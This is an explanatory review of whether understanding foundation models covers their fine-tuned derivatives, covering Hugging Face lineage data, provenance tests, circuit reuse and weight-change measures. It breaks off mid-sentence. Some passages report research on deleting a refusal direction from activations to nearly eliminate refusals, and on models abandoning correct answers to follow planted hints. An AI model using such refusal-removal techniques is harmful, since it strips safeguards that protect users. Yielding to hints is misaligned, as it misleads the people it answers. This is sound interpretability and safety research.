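# Whether understanding a few foundation models covers the many systems built on them

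## How many derivatives exist and how well their origins are recorded

Developers make many AI models and products by modifying or extending an existing model. Interpretability research studies how models work internally. If its findings about one model also hold for the models and products built from it, researchers don't have to study each of those from scratch.

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, for anyone to download. It hosts the largest public collection of such models, and most of the evidence about derivatives (models or systems made from an existing model) comes from its records. Hugging Face records four ways of making a derivative. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data. Adapter training adds a small set of extra weights to a parent model and keeps the parent's own weights fixed.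 Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each model to the parent declared on its page. One of the resulting family trees is five generations deep and starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants. Eighteen of these are direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own, so the other 128 descendants all come through those two models. A researcher who understood IBM's model perfectly would still be two or more steps away from nearly nine tenths of the family, though carefully studying those two fine-tunes would cover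 the first step toward all 128.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models. They turned each model's metadata (its license, languages, task, software library and other tags) into a vector of term frequencies, giving rare terms more weight, and measured the angle between vectors. Models from the same tree are more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent, are on average more similar to each other than either is to the parent. If each child copied its parent with random changes, the opposite would be true, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes. Fine-tuning must therefore push the metadata in a consistent direction. Part of this shift is that children list fewer languages than their parents and drift toward English only.

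The sibling result is based on metadata, so it gives no reason to think that two fine-tunes share more of their internal computation with each other than with their base. Two developers who use the same training library will get similar tags even if one trained on medical notes and the other on erotic fiction. Distances between the models' weights would be more relevant.

### Counting the descendants of Qwen

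The site has grown a lot since that snapshot, and the newer counts focus on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, which developers build on more than any other. Hugging Face (2026) gave two figures in its spring report, and Constellation Research quotes a third from the summer edition. That same month, Alibaba emailed a much larger number to Fortune (2026). The most recent figure is from the autumn edition, as quoted in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

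| Published | Qwen derivatives | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | derivative models in the Qwen family on Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | every model on Hugging Face that tags Qwen | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | derivatives of Qwen-based models on Hugging Face | Constellation Research |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | derivatives of more than 460 open Qwen models, by Alibaba's count | Fortune |
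| December 2026 | over 170,000 | models built on Qwen, on Hugging Face | 凤凰网 |

Alibaba's August figure of 300,000 is about twice the 151,448 that CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, reports for the same month "on Hugging Face alone". That wording suggests that Alibaba also counts models on other sites (it runs one, ModelScope), but a looser definition of a derivative could explain most of the gap. In March, counting everything with a Qwen tag raised the total by about 77%. The same increase applied to 151,448 gives roughly 268,000, not far from Alibaba's number. The 300,000 figure is therefore weak evidence that many more derivatives exist on other sites.

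Even the stricter count includes very different kinds of derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually in quantized form. If all of these are in the 151,448, they make up almost a fifth of it. The total counts GGUF conversions and fine-tunes equally, although conversion involves no new training and fine-tuning may add capabilities the parent model lacked.

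Intermediaries also complicate the count. Google is second in the summer ranking, with 82,506 derivatives, and Unsloth is third. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models. If a developer fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and lists Unsloth as the parent, Qwen gets the credit only if the person counting follows the chain back to its root. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which tracked downloads on the site over five years, accepts both crediting the listed parent and crediting the root, and uses each for different analyses.

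The 151,448 Qwen derivatives are spread across many base models. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, of many sizes and several generations, so there are about 330 derivatives per release on average. A thorough study of one Qwen model covers the family only if its findings also hold for the other releases. Showing that they hold for fine-tunes does not establish this.

### Most derivatives have almost no users

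Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. By August 2026 the site had 2.96 million public models, and according to The AI Wire 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* reports the same figures from the summer edition. This concentration makes it look easier to study the models people use, since 1.5% is about 44,000 models and far fewer are at the top of the list.

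The number of models that account for about half of downloads is less certain. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they counted by pooling the top 200 of each week over 265 weeks. The spring report very likely left out the words "of each week", so 2,875 is the better-supported number.

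The figures for the long tail also conflict. In the summer report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves around 426,000 above that line. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 of 1.88 million models above it, even though they used a stricter rule that counted each user at most once a day. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so either the two analyses measure different things or one contains an error. In both, the tail contributes very little to total downloads.

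Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* points out that Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's files as a download. Automated software makes many of these requests. The small text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, whereas Longpre and colleagues, after removing repeats, counted 2.2 billion for the entire site over five years. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026, so the top of the list is mostly old components that other software loads by default. To reduce this noise, Interconnects counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, limit their analysis to about 1,500 main models from the leading developers.

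### What the counts leave out

All of these numbers cover only public uploads. According to The AI Wire's summary, the summer report excludes private deployments and use through an API (a paid connection to a model on someone else's servers). Several large developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer never receives the weights and the resulting model has no public page, so outside researchers cannot list such models or examine their internals.

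Private copies of open models do not appear in any family tree either, and there may be many. 龙 writes in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that half of the Fortune 500 deploy private or open models of their own through Hugging Face.

The largest omission from counts of models is probably products that change no weights. A customer service bot, for example, may consist of an unmodified model, a long prompt, a document search and some code that lets the model call other programs. The roughly 1.5 million small applications hosted on Hugging Face, called Spaces, give a partial view of such products. 凤凰网 reports that from January to September 2026, agents, tools and the software that connects them made up about 20% of the new Spaces that Hugging Face could classify, up from 3% in 2024. Commercial products mostly run elsewhere, and nobody has a count of them.

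### How a model's parent gets recorded

On Hugging Face, the uploader declares a model's parent in the `base_model` field, in the header of the model card (the text document that describes the model on its page). The site uses this field to build a tag such as `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's name. Similar tags mark adapters, merges and quantized versions. The family trees in Laufer and colleagues' study consist of these declarations, so a model appears to have no parent if its uploader left the field empty, and is linked to the wrong parent if the uploader entered the wrong name.

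Only 67% of the models in the study had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. The field for declaring a parent is in the card, so a model without a card will tend to show up as unrelated to any other. The fact that almost all models in family trees have cards therefore doesn't show that origins are well recorded.

The cards also get shorter from parent to child, by about half on average, or some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or the same words in reverse order, which fine-tuning software inserts when it fills in a template at the end of training. Disclosure of training data, which would help most in guessing what a fine-tune changed inside the model, is also becoming less common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

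Licenses give some idea of how reliable uploaders' entries are. Laufer and colleagues compared licenses across 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that 15% differed, mostly with the child's license being less restrictive. Google's license for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When descendants of Gemma switch license, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. If uploaders get a field with legal consequences wrong, or ignore it, they are unlikely to record the parent model much more accurately.

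One remedy is to fill in missing records by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record derivations, architectures and training methods for their 2,875 most downloaded models, because the site's metadata often lacked them, aiming for at least 90% accuracy. These models accounted for half of all downloads but only 0.15% of the models.

### Testing for a common origin

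A test can find evidence of a model's descent in its weights, without help from the uploader. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) describes one that relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units within a layer. Shuffling the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the parent model's units in place, so similar units tend to stay in the same positions. Two models that started from separate random weights would share this alignment only by chance.

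For two models A and B with the same architecture, the test goes like this:

1. Compute a similarity score between A and B, comparing the first unit of a layer in A with the first unit in B, the second with the second, and so on.
2. Make T copies of A, each with its units in a new random order.
3. Compute the same score between each copy and B.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the original A. Call this number k.

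The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+T}$$

If A and B started independently, A's original order is just one more random order, and its score is equally likely to land at any rank among the T + 1 scores. With 99 copies and none matching the original's score, p is 0.01, and unrelated models would produce a result that extreme at most one time in a hundred. This holds whatever data the two models trained on, which matters because unrelated models trained on the same web text can behave quite similarly.

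Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The tests still worked after long fine-tuning.

These tests fail against someone who wants to hide a model's parent, because that person can shuffle the units before uploading without making the model worse. For this case, the group built a second test that first pairs units across the two models by how they respond to the same inputs. It works even if the units have been shuffled or the architecture has changed. For example, it found which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The second test's p-values are not proven to be valid, although they behaved as they should in the experiments.

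The tests are also limited because they only check whether two models share a starting point. A positive result does not show which model is the parent, or whether both derive from a third. Laufer and colleagues cite one clue to direction, a finding by Sclocchi and colleagues that models with larger weights tend to sit higher in a family tree. The tests do not detect distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights and learns to imitate a teacher's outputs is independent by the tests' definition, even though its behavior came from the teacher.

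Both of these tests need the weights. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena proposed one that works through an API in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They send the same prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models, and record how often the parent and each control produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the child. They declare a derivation only when the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the declared derivations were real, and the method found 80–90% of those that existed. If the controls are all weaker than the suspected parent, the method may declare a derivation where there is none, since two good models may agree simply because both are good.

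### What European law asks of someone who modifies a model

Regulation could also improve records. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The indicative threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original, and the modification must use more than that. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original belongs to the Act's class of models with systemic risk.

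An ordinary fine-tune falls far short of this threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. To reach a third of that, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. A fine-tune on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, a hundred thousand times fewer than needed. For a model of this size, the fixed value is easier to reach but still requires roughly 700 billion tokens. Quantization and merging need little or no training, so a threshold in training compute practically never applies to them.

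A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. Models under a free and open-source license are also exempt from the first two duties, unless they carry systemic risk. The threshold is based on effort, which is a crude guide to how much a model changes, since a short fine-tune can alter behavior a great deal. A company that puts its fine-tune into a product may fall under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what the product is for. For nearly everyone who uploads a fine-tune, the model card remains optional under the guidelines.

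## Whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's circuits

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. A base model is a model at that point, before post-training, the later training to follow instructions or hold conversations. An explanation of how it performs a task will also apply to models fine-tuned from it if fine-tuning reuses its circuits. If fine-tuning builds different circuits, researchers have to work out a new explanation.

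A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is built from layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each token separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum at each token that passes from layer to layer. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. A circuit is a set of heads and MLP blocks that together carry out one computation.

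### Swapping internal states

Activation patching is the standard way to find out whether one part of a model contributes to an answer. With a puzzle about objects in boxes, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same text with the question changed to Box Q. The right answer is now "computer".
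3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value saved from the first run. All later layers then work with the replaced value.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "computer" toward "apple".

If L is the model's score for "apple" minus its score for "computer", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{second}}}{L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}}$$

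An effect of 1 means that this head's output alone was enough to switch the answer, and 0 means that it made no difference.

The same procedure works across two models. A researcher runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copies one state from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model then answers like the fine-tuned one, that state contains the difference between them. That difference may have arisen in an earlier layer, because a state also contains information from the layers before it.

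### The early case for reuse

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tunes on the box puzzle with seven boxes. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models by replacing the output of all other heads with an average value. They measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is the accuracy of the circuit alone divided by the accuracy of the whole model.

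| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with an adapter | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. In Goat, the inherited heads alone do better than all of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning improved them. The other nine points of Goat's accuracy depend on heads outside the circuit. Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat and FLoat from scratch and found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contain the original 72. A list of the heads in the base model's circuit would therefore omit more than half of those involved in the fine-tuned models.

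The heads' roles were more consistent across models. Patching between altered puzzles showed that most heads in the middle of the circuit encode the correct object's position in the list, and that a final group of heads uses this position to retrieve the object's name. This was true of all four models, and the added heads in Goat and FLoat had the same roles. Copying the final group's output from Goat into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level.

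This is good evidence, but the case is favorable, because training on arithmetic doesn't push a model to change how it keeps track of boxes. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning that targets the ability itself. They built small transformers with known abilities, some by compiling a program directly into the weights. One such model could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using data with a planted shortcut. The new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one, so a model could get these examples right by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

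Jain and colleagues often found that fine-tuning kept the original ability and added a small function on top, which they call a wrapper. If the original ability is a function f, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, restored the old behavior. Behavior that seems to have disappeared after fine-tuning may therefore still be recoverable. It is less clear how often this happens in large models, because the shortcut planted in the experiments made a wrapper an easy solution.

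Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, although refusal once seemed a clear example of something that only fine-tuning adds. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. They also computed a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Deleting this direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, as earlier work had found for chat models.

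It did not work in the base version of LLaMA 1 7B, which often refused by claiming not to understand the request. Its web data predate ChatGPT, whereas the other two models may have trained on text containing ChatGPT's refusals. After a comment by the researcher Lawrence Chan, Kissane and colleagues added that developers may also filter modern pretraining data or mix in synthetic text. So some of the reuse in newer models probably comes from developers moving part of the chat training into pretraining. This makes the base model a better guide to the models built on it, but the reuse is little evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model that has seen no such data.

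### One base, three ways to refuse

If fine-tuning only strengthened what the base model already had, different training methods should produce much the same refusal circuit. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to imitate example answers. The second, SFT with reasoning, adds to each example an argument for why the request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

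SFT and its reasoning version used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 harmless and 4,000 related to safety. ORPO needs preference pairs, so it used a somewhat different set of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for every model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

In all three families, the directions moved away from the base model's and from each other. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either did to the reasoning version's. These shifts are compatible with Kissane and colleagues' finding on Gemma, because deleting or adding a direction can work even if it only partly overlaps with the one the model uses.

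For the component-level tests, Nguyen and colleagues patched states between harmful and harmless prompts, first for whole layers and then for the heads and MLP blocks in the five layers with the largest effects. A positive number means a component promotes refusal, and a negative number means it suppresses refusal.

| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | the MLP block in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | effects spread over many MLP blocks |
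| Gemma-2-9B | similar positive effects in all tested components | MLP blocks dominate (−0.44 in layer 39, +0.25 in layer 37), heads near zero | similar positive effects in all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP blocks in the top layers promote refusal | the MLP block in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | the MLP block in layer 32 (+0.48) outweighs every head |

The same suppressing head in Llama is active under all three methods, but its effect varies a lot, from −0.33 under SFT to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 under ORPO.

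The patching experiments did not include the base models, so they can't show which fine-tune stayed closest to its base. They do show that no single account of refusal, including one of the base model, fits all three fine-tunes of Llama. Some of the contrast may come from format. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so their refusals depend on text that the other models never produce. The rankings of components in Gemma are also unstable for SFT and ORPO, with rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39 when the prompts were resampled. Correlations this low are expected if all components have similar effects.

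### Why overlap between circuits is weak evidence

Many comparisons of a base model and its fine-tune report how many components their circuits share. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) shows how misleading this count can be. The paper studies anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull a numerical estimate toward it, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. Each circuit consists of the 5% of edges, or connections between components, that mattered most.

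Base and tuned models shared 64–66% of these edges. Within a single model, the circuits for a low and a high irrelevant number shared only slightly more, 66–71%. Yet circuits nearly always worked when Owusu and colleagues moved them between low and high numbers within a model, but sometimes failed when moved between base and tuned models. For low numbers, Qwen's base circuit recovered 0.917 of the anchoring effect in the base model, while the tuned model's circuit recovered only 0.291 there. Transfer from base to tuned models matters more for this topic, and in that direction Llama's base circuit recovered 0.166 of the effect, compared with 0.408 for the tuned model's own circuit. For high numbers, transfer between base and tuned models often worked about as well as transfer within a model.

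Even unrelated tasks can use the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 17 components that belong to the circuits for all six tasks tested in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen of them are MLP blocks, which are large enough to do different things for different tasks. Finding the same MLP block in the circuits of a base model and its fine-tune is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tune reuses the base model's circuit.

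The same problem affects a comparison of training methods by Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (already a chat model) on science questions and found that 52% of the heads in the original circuit were also in the circuit after SFT, compared with 68% after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. But the SFT circuit contains 46% of all heads in the model, so a random selection of that size would include 46% of the original circuit, and 52% is barely above chance. After reinforcement learning, the overlap expected by chance is 51%, so the 68% indicates some preservation.

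Rojas Nunez and colleagues made this second model by training the SFT model further. Either reinforcement learning restored heads that SFT had dropped, or the circuit search gives noisy results. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would help show which explanation is right.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning adds circuit components mainly in the middle and later layers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that SFT on worked mathematical reasoning brings many additional attention heads into use in these layers, and that most remain in use until the end of training. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also finds that most added and deleted edges are in the middle layers, with little change in the early ones.

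### The same heads, used in a new format

The best recent evidence for reuse comes from intervening on attention heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a hint toward a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

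To test whether post-training had built the tendency to follow hints into the attention heads, the researchers replaced the heads' weights in the post-trained model with those from the base model. The model still followed hints about as often. They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, and mostly through the same heads.

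An audit of the base models could easily have missed this, because in chat format most of them rarely answered correctly and so had few correct answers to change. In plain text, the same models often followed hints. How strongly a model built on the base follows hints also depends on its fine-tuning. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B is clearly less susceptible than Tulu 3, which another developer made from the same base. Gupta and colleagues caution that the circuit plays only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions.

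### The same information, a different answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what a model represents from what it answers. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries. For each text, he recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer "AI" to "human".

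His measure is sensitivity, d′, from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and a negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts all scores equally.

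Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with a drop in 14 of 18 comparisons. But linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, still separated the two kinds of text well in every model. Probes trained on the base model also worked on the post-trained model with little loss when they read the activations at the tokens of the text itself. Many of these probes scored close to perfect, which can hide small losses, but the largest loss on the harder chat messages was only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper layers was larger, between 0.7 and 1.9.

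Laubrock looked for the responsible weights using model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. It works without adjustment here because both models started from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A combined model with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. The early layers therefore determined the outcome, contrary to the usual view that fine-tuning mainly changes later ones. However, both combined models scored outside the range of the two originals, so stitching itself creates some effects.

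Patching then showed where in the prompt the change occurred. Halfway up the network, replacing the SFT model's states at the text tokens with the base model's had almost no effect. Replacing the states at the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, nearly the base level. Patching OLMo 2 7B at this depth gave the same result. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states at the text tokens carried part of the difference, so its representation of the text had changed somewhat.

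### When post-training repairs the answer

On a second task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. In the two base models he studied most closely, probes could detect perfectly whether a statement was true, but the models' answers did not reflect it. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′, which measures how well the answers distinguish true statements from false ones, from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus and from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2.

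The two models improved in different ways. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's layer 12 states into the base model at only the statement's tokens transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved encoding. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement's tokens transferred at most 23% of the improvement, most of which appeared at the tokens after the statement. The same kind of training can therefore improve answers by changing a representation in one model and mostly by changing how it is used in another.

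OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contain 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true, but a search found none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test whether such examples affect whether post-training helps or harms a judgment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of German news texts added. In one version the added judgments were correct. In others they had random labels, followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, or concerned the article's topic instead.

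With correct labels, d′ on new texts from the same source reached 4.28, compared with −0.30 for conversations alone. It also rose to 2.18 on the local newspaper articles and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. Probes showed almost no change in how the models represented the texts.

The failure on chat messages was predictable from the base model. A probe trained on the base model to recognize AI-written news ranks human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, because the features that distinguish AI-written articles tend to distinguish human chat messages too. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual messages correlated with this probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Fine-tuning had connected the answer to a signal already in the base model. The study does not explain why OLMo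 2's official fine-tuning made it worse at recognizing AI text, since the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

### What reuse means

A fine-tuned model can reuse the base model's information, the components that process it, or the way the answer depends on those components. Evidence for one kind of reuse is weak evidence for the others. For example, if a base model represents whether a request is harmful, a model fine-tuned from it very likely does too, but this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, or that it refuses them through the mechanism found in the base model.

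An account of the base model is still useful as a hypothesis about a fine-tune. Prakash and colleagues showed a good way to test it. They ran the base circuit inside the fine-tuned model, compared it with random sets of components, and then checked what the components did. There is little reason to start from scratch if the circuit recovers nearly all of the behavior, as in Vicuna, but the account needs to be redone for a model where it recovers a sixth, as Llama's anchoring circuit did for low numbers.

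Studying the base model shows which signals are available, and knowing the fine-tuning data gives some idea of which ones fine-tuning will connect to the answer. In Laubrock's experiment, knowing both was enough to predict an error on a kind of text that the fine-tuning judgments did not include. Most public derivatives have model cards that reveal little about their fine-tuning data, so researchers can identify the available signals but can't predict which ones fine-tuning will connect to the answer.

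## Measuring how far a derivative has moved from its base

Testing a base model's circuit inside every fine-tune takes a lot of work. A single number for how far a fine-tune has moved from its base would help researchers decide which models need testing. They can compute such a number from the weights, the activations, features extracted from the activations, or the outputs, but these measures often disagree.

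### Distance between weights

Call the base model's weights $\theta^0$, the derivative's weights $\theta^1$, and the number of weights n. The Euclidean distance adds up the squared changes:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta^1_i - \theta^0_i)^2}$$

Dividing d by the length of $\theta^0$ gives a relative distance. *RAFT* (2026), a paper on reducing what models forget during fine-tuning, reports an average relative distance of 0.0524 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The change was about 5% of the size of the weights.

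Another measure is the share of weights that changed at all:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of weights where } \theta^1_i \neq \theta^0_i}{n}$$

Euclidean distance from the base and the share of weights changed can give different impressions. Suppose a base model has 100 weights. Model A differs from it by 1.0 in one weight, and model B differs by 0.1 in every weight. Both are at distance 1 from the base, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$, but the share of changed weights is 1% for A and 100% for B.

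### Sparse updates under reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. They counted methods that train on preference pairs, such as ORPO and DPO, as reinforcement learning.

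The few changed weights were spread over nearly all weight matrices, and the updates had almost full rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix. A rank-1 adapter, for example, can change every weight in a matrix, but only along one direction. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks, the updates from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum rank. Random changes to a tenth of the entries of a large matrix would almost always give full rank too, so this result is less surprising than it sounds.

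The share of weights that change in training depends mostly on how close the training text is to what the model would already write. Reinforcement learning as such doesn't seem to be the reason most weights stay the same. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers the model itself had written, about 91% of the weights stayed the same, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only 7–8% unchanged.

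Much of the sparsity also comes from how computers store weights. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same effect in a model with 30 billion parameters.

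If rounding is responsible, more precise storage should remove the sparsity. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that training in a 32-bit format produced models that performed identically with no sparsity. So a report that 70% of the weights did not change often means that they changed by too little to store.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the test for equality. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which is loose for small weights and strict for large ones. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test fitted to bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. The gap between the methods remains, but the range for reinforcement learning is much wider than Mukherjee and colleagues found.

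Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55–0.60 (weights changed in both runs divided by weights changed in either), compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights will visibly change, and researchers could in principle study that model to predict these changes in derivatives that do not exist yet.

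### Few changed weights, large changes in behavior

A small change to the weights can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. Their headline result is a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. However, they also list an earlier measurement of 88.2% for the model before this training, so much of that gain may come from the test setup.

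Thirteen trained numbers are not thirteen changed weights, however. The method computes each new weight matrix W′ from the old one:

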